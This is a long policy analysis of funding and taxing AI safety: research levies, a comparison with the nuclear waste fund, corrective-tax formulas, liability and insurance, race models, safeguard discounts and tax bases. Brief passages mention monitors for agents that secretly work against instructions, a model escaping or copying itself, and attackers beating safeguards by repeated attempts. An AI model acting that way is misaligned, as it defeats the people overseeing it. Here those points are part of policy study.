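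The argument about influence continued after the industry lost control of the money. The call for proposals for the new center, worth an initial £10 million, required applicants to form partnerships outside universities and listed "industry" among the possible partners. Campaigners objected that this could let gambling companies back in, and that some of the research themes treated harm as a problem with individual gamblers instead of with the products. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025) reported that UKRI revised the call seven times. UKRI said that nobody had to work with the gambling industry, and that it would allow such work only for a limited time and only where the research couldn't be done well without it.

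Academics also disagreed about researchers who had taken industry money. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said it was good practice to make them wait five years before applying. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that nearly every established gambling researcher had received money from GambleAware, a charity funded by the industry's voluntary payments. A ban would have left UKRI with almost no experienced researchers to fund.

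AI safety has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. Many of its researchers have worked for a developer, taken a developer's grant or relied on free access to its models. A five-year ban would exclude much of the field's expertise. A better approach would apply the strictest rules to the people who score applications, barring them from working for a paying developer or owning its shares. Applicants could disclose their past funding and still compete.

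Gambling researchers can learn a lot from surveys and patient records, but many AI safety projects need a developer's cooperation. In return, the developer may ask to approve the paper. Grant terms should forbid such approval but allow a short delay, perhaps 60 days, when a paper describes a weakness the developer needs time to fix. The grant-maker should decide whether a delay is justified.

The British government also had trouble with the transition, because some charities that had relied on the industry's voluntary payments needed money before the new system was ready to fund them. In March 2026, a year after the levy began, ministers were inviting these charities to apply to a hastily created stopgap fund, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). Organizations that study AI safety could face the same gap if developers stopped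 donating on the day a levy became law. The first levy payments should reach these organizations at least a few months before donations are expected to end.

It is too early to judge the research itself. The larger projects haven't started, and it will take years to find out whether any of this work reduces harm. So far, the levy shows that within about a year a government can replace voluntary industry money with a larger compulsory sum and let an independent body choose the projects.

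### The Nuclear Waste Fund

A much older earmarked fund in the United States shows how badly the spending of such money can fail. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, companies that ran nuclear plants paid fees to the federal government. In return, the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by January 31, 1998, and to bury it permanently. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site.

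The government never opened the Yucca Mountain repository. The Obama administration suspended the project, and Congress refused the Trump administration's requests to revive it for fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) explains that Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows officials to consider for permanent disposal. But the project has no funding, and most of the used fuel remains at the power plants.

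The money kept growing, as the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* shows.

| Nuclear waste program, 1983 to fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Received from commercial nuclear companies | $21.8 billion |
| Interest and other gains | $37.3 billion |
| Received from the government for defense waste | $3.8 billion |
| Spent on Yucca Mountain and other work on the first repository | $7.5 billion |
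| Spent on everything else | $4.0 billion |
| Balance | $51.4 billion |

In fiscal 2025 alone, the fund earned $1.9 billion in interest, while the whole waste program spent $22 million.

The law called this a "separate" fund, but the Department of Energy couldn't spend the money on its own. Congress had to appropriate it each year, and those appropriations counted toward that year's federal spending limits, as Bearden (2015) told a House subcommittee in *Nuclear Waste Fund*. The repository therefore competed with other federal programs for money, even though nuclear companies had already paid for it through the fund.

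Federal accounting made this worse. The government counted the fees as reducing the deficit in the year it received them, so the unspent balance couldn't also offset the cost of future work on waste, as Cawley (2015) testified for the Congressional Budget Office. The Treasury had in effect borrowed the money and spent it elsewhere, leaving the fund with government bonds. The bonds are a real claim on the Treasury, but the government has to find the cash again to honor them.

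The nuclear companies went to court to challenge the need for the fee while the repository had no clear future, and the government stopped collecting it in May 2014. They also sued for the cost of storing fuel that the government had promised to remove. Those damages come from general taxation, not the Nuclear Waste Fund, even though the program was supposed to cost taxpayers nothing. The damages had reached $5.3 billion by September 2015, and a later audit put the government's liability at $44.5 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*.

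A research levy would be harder to block than the repository. The repository needed a single site, so opponents could stop the whole program by stopping that site. Research money goes to dozens of projects, and the others can continue if one is blocked. But an AI levy with the same budget rules could still fail as the repository's funding did. Congress could collect $100 million a year, appropriate $15 million of it and use the rest to make the deficit look smaller.

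The best protection is to let the grant-maker spend the money without a new vote each year. Congress could also have the levy's rate fall automatically when unspent money exceeds, say, two years of grants, and stay lower until the surplus is gone. A committee that blocked the spending would then soon lose the revenue too. The penalties that Eyal and Arbel propose spending on research would need the same standing permission to spend.

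### The developers' voluntary fund

AI developers already have a shared research fund, but it is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum. Three charitable funders and Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, also contributed. Together they put in a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Britain's gambling levy provides more than twice that amount for research every year.

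The fund has paid out two rounds of grants. The second, announced in December 2025, gave just over $5 million to 11 organizations, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, a safety lab, got money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cyberattack risks of agents that can operate a computer. A supervisor could use the results of this independent research.

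The fund's independence has weakened. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally ran it but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, has managed the money since then. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, and it doesn't mention any new contributions. There is no sign that the Forum has chosen projects to suit its members, but a researcher who wants a second grant now has to apply to an organization whose members make the models under study.

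Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding this fund to start their AI Assessment Fund, which would pay evaluators. Research and evaluation should have separate budgets. Evaluations have deadlines and research usually doesn't, so in a common fund the evaluations would tend to use up the money first.

### Three meanings of "pays for itself"

Saying that a research levy "pays for itself" could mean that it costs the government nothing, that its benefits exceed its cost, or that the developers get their money back. Any one of these can be true without the others.

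A levy that raises $100 million to fund $100 million of research would normally still leave the government short, because developers would deduct the levy from their taxable profits. At the federal rate of 21 percent, profitable developers would owe $21 million less in corporate tax, so general taxpayers would cover about a fifth of the research. To break even, the government would have to collect about $127 million or forbid the deduction.

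This test also doesn't measure the quality of the research, and it gives its best result when the levy adds the least to research funding. If Congress cuts existing grants by $60 million, the budget comes out $39 million ahead even after the lost tax revenue. The Nuclear Waste Fund did very well by this measure for three decades because it collected fees and spent very little.

A levy could also save its payers money, the third meaning, because safety research can make products more reliable. Suppose $100 million of research would save each of the five developers in the earlier example $30 million by preventing failures. The industry would save $150 million, but no single company would spend $100 million to save $30 million. A levy could fund the research by making all five contribute.

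Even then, some developers would lose money. If the five paid in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay $75 million to save $30 million, while the smallest would pay $250,000 for the same saving. If developers expected joint research to save them more than it cost, they could already fund it through the Frontier Model Forum. Their small contributions so far suggest that they don't expect this, or that each hopes the others will pay. The savings are too speculative to include in a bill's cost estimate.

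### Jones's estimate of worthwhile spending

The second meaning, benefits above cost, matters most for the public. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to estimate how much spending on AI risk would be worthwhile. Jones starts with the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of preventing one death. If AI gives each person a 1 percent chance of dying, avoiding that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than yearly US output per person.

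Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 is $5,000 per person a year, or about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Jones then builds a model that accounts for how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, the model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, which is roughly $300 billion in the United States. He also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to respond to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

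The calculation gives no value to people who haven't been born yet. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without any special concern for the distant future. This makes the argument more useful to a government, whose voters are all alive now.

But the answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, Klement reports that one version of the model gives spending of 8.3 percent of GDP when the assumed risk is halved. It gives 5.9 percent with the original risk if spending can remove only a fifth of it instead of half, and 29.5 percent when it counts future generations. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised an early version as "admirably bold" and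 pointed to the huge uncertainty in its inputs.

The weakest input is the estimate of how much each dollar reduces the risk. If research doesn't reduce the risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however likely a catastrophe is. Experts debate the probability of a catastrophe, but there is very little evidence on how much an extra $100 million in grants would lower it.

At the same value of $10 million per life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $100 million levy would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 34 million. That is probably an easy test to pass, but no one could measure so small a change, so people could claim that a mediocre research program passes as readily as a brilliant one. The calculation supports having a levy, but it doesn't help a grant-maker choose which projects to fund.

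Jones's 1 percent of GDP covers anything that reduces the risk, not just research. The pandemic spending he compares it with was mostly lost economic activity. Output lost by developing AI more slowly would count in the same way, even if no money went to research.

### How much the field could spend well

At IFP's rate per technical employee, $300 billion would pay for more than 850,000 people a year, thousands of times the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Some of the money could go to computing power, since experiments on large models are expensive, but people would still have to design the experiments and interpret the results.

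Recent grant rounds suggest a much lower limit for now. The AI Safety Fund's 11 grants averaged a little under $500,000. If all of its 100 or so applicants wanted similar amounts, they requested about $50 million in total. Nobody knows how many of the rejected proposals were good. That round covered only a few subjects, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and tests of AI agents, so the whole field could spend more. The Alignment Project's first round, worth about $36 million, went to projects in eight countries.

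A $100 million annual levy would be almost three times the size of that round. That is ambitious but plausible if the money arrives gradually and some of it pays to train new researchers. Copying the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, 1.1 percent, would be a mistake. The five developers, with $400 billion in combined revenue, would pay $4.4 billion, and researchers would receive a fifth of that, or $880 million, in the first year. Much of it would go to weak projects or to bidding up the salaries of people who already work on safety.

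Congress could instead start at $50 million and let the total rise by up to half each year, which would allow about $170 million in the fourth year. The grant-maker would publish how many proposals its reviewers rated worth funding and how many of those it turned down for lack of money. The levy would rise if it was turning down good proposals, and would fall the following year if it had funded all of them and still had money left.

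## Setting a tax to match the risk of harm

A research levy should raise about as much as researchers can spend well. The size of a corrective tax depends instead on the harm that a developer's choices may cause other people. The tax is meant to make a risky choice as expensive for the developer as it is for society, so it would work even if the government spent the money on roads.

### Deriving the tax

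Let q be the amount of a risky activity, such as the number of customers who use a model. B(q) is the benefit to the developer and its customers after the cost of running the model, and H(q) is the expected harm to everyone else. Society gains most when B(q) − H(q) is as large as possible. At that point, q*, one more customer adds exactly as much benefit as expected harm:

B′(q*) = H′(q*)

Here B′ and H′ are the benefit and the harm that one more customer adds. The developer and its customers don't bear H, so they keep going until B′(q) = 0, which is too far. If the government charges t for each customer, they stop where B′(q) = t. The right tax is therefore:

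t = H′(q*)

Suppose each extra customer adds $30 a year of expected harm. With a yearly tax of $30 per customer, a customer who gains $200 a year from the model keeps using it, and one who gains only $20 stops. The government doesn't need to know how much each customer gains.

H leaves out harm that the developer's customers already take into account. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses business, so it has its own reason to fix the problem. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models such errors and finds that competition generally leads firms like the agency to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may still spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit of making it safer. Tsoy's model doesn't cover catastrophes, which mostly harm outsiders.

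The tax per customer should equal the expected harm from adding one more customer, which can be far below the average harm per customer. If a model with 10 million customers causes $100 million of expected harm a year, the average is $10 per customer. But if most of that risk exists as soon as the model is running, an extra customer may add only a few cents. A $10 tax would then discourage useful business and leave the risk almost unchanged.

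### Putting a number on the risk

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion. A tenfold disagreement about the risk therefore changes the tax tenfold. For a model with $10 billion in annual sales, the tax would be 1 percent of sales at the lower estimate and 10 percent at the higher one.

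Setting the tax too high or too low can cost society hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Suppose the model is worth $600 million a year to its developer and customers. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, society gains $500 million a year from having the model, and a $1 billion tax would shut it down and lose that gain. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the model costs society $400 million a year more than it is worth, and a $100 million tax would let it continue.

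Estimates of the largest AI risks vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 5 to 10 percent, and a 75 percent estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a race at full speed. These estimates cover different events and periods, so a tax office couldn't simply average them.

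For extinction risk, the formula produces a tax so large that it amounts to a ban. At Jones's $10 million per life, a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing every American is an expected loss of about $340 billion a year, more than the revenue of the largest developer in the earlier five-firm example. A government that believes the estimate might as well impose an explicit ban.

The tax also wouldn't compensate anyone. A government that saved $100 million a year would need 10,000 years to collect $1 trillion, ignoring interest. But the tax can reward precautions. If it falls in proportion to the risk, a safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would cut the developer's tax by $50 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

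### Liability after a disaster

Courts could instead make the developer pay for the harm it actually causes. Nobody would have to estimate the risk in advance, and a developer could act on what it knew about its own model. But a developer with $200 billion in assets can pay at most $200 billion of a $1 trillion loss. If the annual risk of that loss is 1 in 10,000, it expects to pay $20 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986.

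The shortfall also reduces the developer's incentive to take precautions. Halving the risk saves it only $10 million a year in expected liability, so it won't buy the $30 million safeguard. It has even less reason to buy it if it expects the government to rescue it, or if its assets would lose most of their value in the disaster. It would face no liability for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

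Victims also have to show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a hospital can't prove which model a hacker used, the developer may face almost no expected liability, however rich it is.

Punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant, can't help after the disaster because the developer has no money left. They could help after a smaller accident with the same cause. Suppose there is also a 1-in-100 chance each year of a $1 billion accident. If the court adds $8 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected liability rises by $80 million a year, which equals the share of the disaster's expected yearly harm that the developer couldn't pay.

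This works only if the smaller accident comes first and the court can judge how much worse it might have been. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, the punitive damages are eight times the compensation, but if the chance of the larger disaster were 1 in 1,000, the court would have to award punitive damages of $80 billion, or 80 times the compensation.

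Compulsory insurance adds money to the developer's own assets. The table assumes that the insurer pays first, charges exactly the expected loss and lowers the premium when the risk falls.

| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost | Saving from halving the risk | Does it buy the $30 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax that falls with the risk | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Liability alone | $20 million | $10 million | No |
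| Liability and $300 billion of insurance | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| Liability and $500 billion of insurance | $70 million | $35 million | Yes |

Insurance can also make a developer careless, because someone else pays for the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to counteract this. They can inspect a developer, charge more for risky behavior, refuse coverage or pay for safety research. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, thinks these efforts could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers and competitors put little pressure on developers to prevent them.

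Insurers normally exclude such catastrophes, so Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against them, preferably through one specialized insurer that the developers own together. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because that would just move money around within the same company.

Finding $500 billion of coverage would still be hard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests combining a jointly owned insurer, like the one that American nuclear plants use, with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. The rest of the industry could have to pay whatever the developer responsible for the disaster couldn't. This would give developers a strong reason to watch one another, but their scrutiny would affect a careless developer only if they could charge it more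 or make it change its practices.

A government can use a tax and liability together, as long as it doesn't charge twice for the same harm. In the example, a developer that already expects to pay $20 million in damages should owe a tax of $80 million.

### When developers and regulators disagree

The tax and liability calculations so far assume that the developer and the government agree on the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when they don't. In their model, one developer can release an AI system to everyone, test it on a limited group or hold it back. After a test, the developer either releases the system or withdraws it. The developer is at least as optimistic as the public, and the government can't observe the developer's beliefs.

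Imagine a system that is worth $1 billion a year to its users. If it turns out to be dangerous, releasing it to everyone would cause $20 billion of harm a year. The regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, so it expects $2 billion of harm a year. The developer thinks the chance is 1 percent and expects $200 million.

A tax on realized harm works like liability for a developer that can pay for any amount of harm. If a developer expects a tax bill of $200 million and the system is worth more than that to it, it will release the system, even if the regulator expects society to lose $1 billion. Setting the tax above the actual harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was.

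A tax on expected harm does better because the developer has to pay the regulator's estimate of $2 billion, whatever its own estimate. The developer won't release the system untested, but it will want to test it on too many people. It is 99 percent sure that a test will clear the system for sale, while the regulator is only 90 percent sure, so the developer sees more value in a larger test than the regulator does.

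Guerreiro and his co-authors derive a tax that corrects this too, but it depends on the developer's own beliefs. Optimists would pay more, so every developer would claim to be more worried than it was.

Their alternative is a two-stage rule. The regulator first compares the expected benefit of immediate release with the expected harm. If the benefit is larger, the developer can release the system to everyone. If the harm is larger, the regulator allows only a test with a limited number of users. After seeing the results, it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

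In the example, suppose testing on 1 percent of users for a year would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous. The test gives users $10 million of value and causes $20 million of expected harm, a net cost of $10 million. The regulator then has a 90 percent chance of being able to approve a system worth $1 billion a year. The test is clearly better than releasing the system now or banning it.

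Real tests may reveal nothing. In the model, a larger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm, so the regulator limits the test to a size that balances the two. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the limit and so tests on exactly the number of people allowed.

A tax can have the same effect as this rule if it takes all of the developer's revenue whenever the developer departs from the permitted number of users. Such a tax works as permission to sell, and so does the best ordinary tax per user in the model, whose rate after the test is zero for a beneficial system and 100 percent of the price for a harmful one.

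The limit on users also works under limited liability, where developers can't pay more than their revenue, because it doesn't depend on their ability to pay. In that case, a tax on realized harm no longer deters the worst risks, and a tax on expected harm still leads to tests that are too large.

However, Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the risk and the developer is right, the rule blocks useful systems. The researchers accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the risk.

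The proposed testing stage also suits some harms better than others. If a model spreads false information, testing it on 1 percent of users exposes society to roughly 1 percent of the harm. If a model can help make a biological weapon, one malicious user in the test group may be enough to cause the full harm. Trained evaluators should test for that danger in a secure setting before any customers take part.

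When a release can't be reversed, the two stages become one. The regulator should allow it if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. This rule applies to publishing a model's weights. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can still cut off access, and publish the weights only if that goes well. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary version of the first step.

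### When developers are racing

A tax that makes AI development more expensive doesn't always make it safer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the market, while a disaster hurts every developer. Two equations describe what the computing power achieves:

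performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. "Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster.

A tax on computing power leads developers to buy less of it for both safety work and model performance. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but weaker models are easier to control. For identical developers, the tax lowers the risk of disaster only when θ is greater than α/β.

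If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. A tax that makes developers halve both kinds of spending would then raise the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent if θ is 1.5, but lower them by 16 percent if θ is 0.5. The researchers checked their rule by solving the model for many combinations of numbers, which is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so taxing all computing power is risky. Taxing only the computing power used for performance would make safety work relatively cheaper, but it would encourage developers to relabel performance work as safety work, as a tax credit for safety research would. The researchers suggest studying a discount on computing power for developers that commit to a given level of safety.

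Gan's model of a race adds a second problem for corrective taxes. Three developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The first to reach AI that beats top human experts has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but going faster leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

| What the developers take into account | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
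|---|---|---|
| Only their own losses, with a prize for speed | 18 months | 75% |
| The losses of all three, with a prize for speed | about 37 months | 33% |
| Only their own losses, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule that maximizes their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

The second row shows the effect of a tax that charges each developer for the losses it might cause the other two. Such a tax would cut the risk by more than half, but the developers would still race because each could take the prize from the others. To match the common rule, the tax would also have to cancel the advantage of getting ahead, which in Gan's numbers is worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff for every month it gains.

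Gan's numbers are illustrative and based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the same tax cuts it to about 8 percent, and the common rule cuts it to about 4 percent. The numbers also include only the developers' own losses. A tax that covered the public's losses would be much larger and would slow the race further, possibly more than the common rule would.

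Charging only one developer is much less effective. When one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule and the other two are free to respond, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. A corrective tax would have the same weakness if a developer's main competitors could escape it.

Developers may sometimes slow down without a tax. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Pausing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research advances faster or the firms care more about the future. For intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pausing are stable, because each firm does best by copying the other. A government might then only need to convince each firm that the other will slow down.

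### The first model at a new level of capability

A tax per ton suits greenhouse gases because each ton does about the same harm, whoever emits it. The harm from AI models varies more. The first model that can design a new pathogen may create a serious new danger, while the fifth adds little because anyone who wanted that help could already get it.

Suppose five equally popular models together cause $1 billion of expected harm. The first one released causes $900 million of it, and each of the others causes $25 million. A tax on use that raised $1 billion would charge each developer $200 million. The developer that released first would pay $700 million less than the expected harm from its model, while each developer that waited would pay $175 million more than the expected harm from its own.

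*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two dangers. "State hazard" comes from having a model in use and grows with every month it runs. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties and depends on how far the developer advances the frontier. A tax on use targets state hazard but does little to address step hazard.

A two-part tax could cover both dangers by charging the developer once for extending the frontier and then regularly while it runs the model. Gan assumes that each danger accounts for half the risk. If the total is $100 million and the model runs for two years, the developer would owe $50 million for the advance and $25 million a year for use.

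The first payment should be proportional to the size of the advance. If only large jumps were taxable, a developer could release ten small improvements and owe nothing. The payment should be due when the developer finishes training the model, because a model could escape during internal use, before it is released. A proportional tax would give developers a reason to hide what their models can do, so the government would need its own tests to measure each advance.

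Slowing down helps only if developers use the extra time to make progress in safety research. Otherwise, the same advance creates the same step hazard, and a slower developer runs each intermediate model for longer. In Gan's race model, if safety knowledge didn't grow, the racing developers wouldn't choose to delay and a common rule wouldn't require it.

### Taxes against quantity limits

A government that wants less of a risky activity can tax it or limit its amount. With perfect information, the result is the same. The choice matters because officials don't know how much developers and their customers would lose by cutting back. A tax sets what developers pay for each unit of the activity but leaves the number of units uncertain, while a limit sets the number of units but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

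The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with limits on quantity in 1974. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain his main result in an earlier version of their paper. A limit is better when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply and the cost of cutting back changes slowly, because a small mistake in the tax then causes a large and harmful change in quantity. A tax is better in the opposite case.

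Suppose officials set a tax or a limit that would be ideal if their estimates were right, then learn that each unit is worth $10 million more to developers than estimated. In the first row below, each additional unit is worth $1 million less to the developer than the one before it and does $4 million more harm. In the second row, each additional unit is worth $4 million less and does $1 million more harm.

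| How the next unit differs from the last | Ideal increase | Increase under the tax | Increase under the limit | Loss from the tax | Loss from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $1 million less, does $4 million more harm | 2 units | 10 units | 0 | $160 million | $10 million |
| Worth $4 million less, does $1 million more harm | 2 units | 2.5 units | 0 | $0.6 million | $10 million |

A tax is a reasonable response to harms that build up gradually, such as spam or small frauds. The ten-thousandth fake review does about as much harm as the nine-thousandth. But a model that can almost copy itself to other computers may do little harm, while a slightly more capable one may be impossible to stop. If officials set the tax a little too low, a developer could cross that threshold.

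Officials may also not know which users cause the harm. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) compares policies by how well they limit the worst possible outcome. A ceiling on each user's quantity is best if the heaviest users might be the most harmful, or if officials don't know. If officials have good evidence that heavy users do less harm per unit, a tax equal to the average harm is better.

The heaviest users of a model that answers questions about viruses may well be vaccine laboratories. A ceiling on use would hurt them and might not stop a terrorist who needs only a few answers. Checking users' identities before granting access would work better, because the danger depends more on who the user is than on how much they ask.

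A limit on risk has different problems from a limit on use. The AI Futures Project suggests that no company should be allowed to create more than about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month. Gan points out that such a ceiling controls the risk but leaves the delay uncertain. If safety research is unproductive, a developer may have to wait years. A rule that reserves a set share of computing power for safety fixes the development dates but leaves the risk uncertain.

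In Gan's scenario, a government can promise both a ceiling and a delay of at most a year only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as his central estimate. If research is slightly more productive than that minimum, one policy that keeps both promises cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive.

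In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards increase spending on safety, but strict ones also reduce profits and may lead the supplier to leave the market. That is a loss when the harm is an occasional rude or mistaken answer, but it may be the right result when the harm is an epidemic and the supplier can't meet the standard.

A release condition works better than a tax when crossing a threshold could cause a disaster, the developer couldn't pay for the damage, and a test can show which side of the threshold a model is on. Without such a test, a release condition is no better than a tax that nobody can calculate. Once a model has met the condition, a modest tax can still cover the gradual harms from its use.

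### A discount for verified safeguards

A tax based on revenue has the same weakness as a flat fee: the developer would owe $100 million with or without the $30 million safeguard. A discount for verified safeguards could restore the incentive:

tax = expected harm without safeguards × (1 − share of the harm that the safeguards prevent)

If evaluators find that a safeguard prevents half of the expected harm, the developer owes $50 million instead of $100 million. A flat 20 percent discount for any developer with a safety certificate would save the developer only $20 million, too little to pay for this safeguard. It would also give the same discount to a developer whose $1 million safeguard earned the certificate but achieved almost nothing.

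Evaluators can't directly observe a fall in risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. They can measure how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, but that rate can be very misleading. If a safeguard blocks 90 percent of attempts, an attacker who tries 20 different approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, has an 88 percent chance of getting through at least once. A 90 percent tax discount for that safeguard would be far too large. The discount should depend on whether skilled people fail to get past the safeguard after trying for days or weeks.

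Developers could game the discount. They could design a safeguard that stops little besides the evaluators' known attacks, or weaken it after the test because customers complained about refusals. They might concentrate on protections that are easy to demonstrate, such as filters for dangerous words, and neglect the harder problem of getting the model to follow instructions when nobody is monitoring it. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax can leave loopholes that encourage even more harmful activity.

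A larger tax makes cheating more tempting. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, falsely reporting that a safeguard halves the risk would save a developer $50 million a year in tax. At 1 in 1,000, it would save $500 million, more than 1,400 times IFP's estimate of the annual cost of a technical employee. This is another reason not to let developers choose their evaluators. Evaluators should also keep some of their tests secret.

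The government could also collect the full tax first and refund part of it later. The developer would pay $100 million at release, and evaluators would test the model through ordinary customer accounts during the year. If the safeguard still worked at the end of the year, the developer would get $50 million back. A developer that switched the safeguard off in March would lose the refund. The government would have to pay refunds promptly, or developers would treat them as worthless.

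Even genuine safeguards may reduce the total risk by less than the tests suggest, because developers can respond by moving faster. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If developers kept their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. The discount should therefore apply to the tax on running a model, while the charge for extending the frontier should fall only if evaluators find that the advance itself has become safer.

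## Choosing what to charge on and finding out who really pays

A tax on running a model and a charge for extending the frontier both need a tax base, a quantity that officials can count and multiply by a rate. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies, automation and wealth. Most of these would raise revenue, protect workers or make data centers pay for the costs they impose on their neighbors, but six bases could plausibly support a safety charge.

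Faivre and Cen suggest that officials must be able to check the base of a charge against records, and that the base should suit the charge's purpose. A corrective tax needs a base that is close to the harm and that the company can still reduce, or the tax can't change what the company does. A charge that funds oversight only needs a base that shows which companies create the oversight work.

| Tax base | How officials would measure it | How closely it follows risk | How a firm could shrink it without reducing risk |
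|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Developer's logs, checked against data-center records | Moderately, but less than it used to | Train less and let the model reason for longer when it answers |
| Training data | Size of the data files | Weakly, because content matters more than size | Train on the same data repeatedly |
| Tokens or calls sold | Bills and server logs | Moderately for everyday misuse, not at all for training | Pack more work into each call, or run the model privately |
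| Revenue | Audited accounts | Weakly | Bundle AI with other products |
| AI spending | Audited accounts, split by activity | Moderately, because frontier models are expensive | Record the spending under another heading |
| Flat sum per release, by risk tier | Number of releases and evaluators' results | Closely, if the tests are good | Combine several releases, or keep the model in-house |

### Training computation and data

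Several US laws already use 10^26 training operations as a threshold, so a tax on training computation could borrow their definitions. Some of the worst dangers begin before anyone buys access to the model, and the tax would already apply then. At a rate of $10 million per 10^26 operations, a developer that used 3 × 10^26 would owe $30 million.

However, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation has become a worse guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such models do better when they spend more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was very probably below the 10^26 threshold.

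A developer could therefore train with 2 × 10^26 operations, let the model think for longer, and owe $20 million instead of $30 million. The model might be just as good at breaking into computers. A tax on training would also miss the operations used to answer prompts. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that OpenAI uses roughly 10^27 of these a year, about as many as it takes to train one of the largest models.

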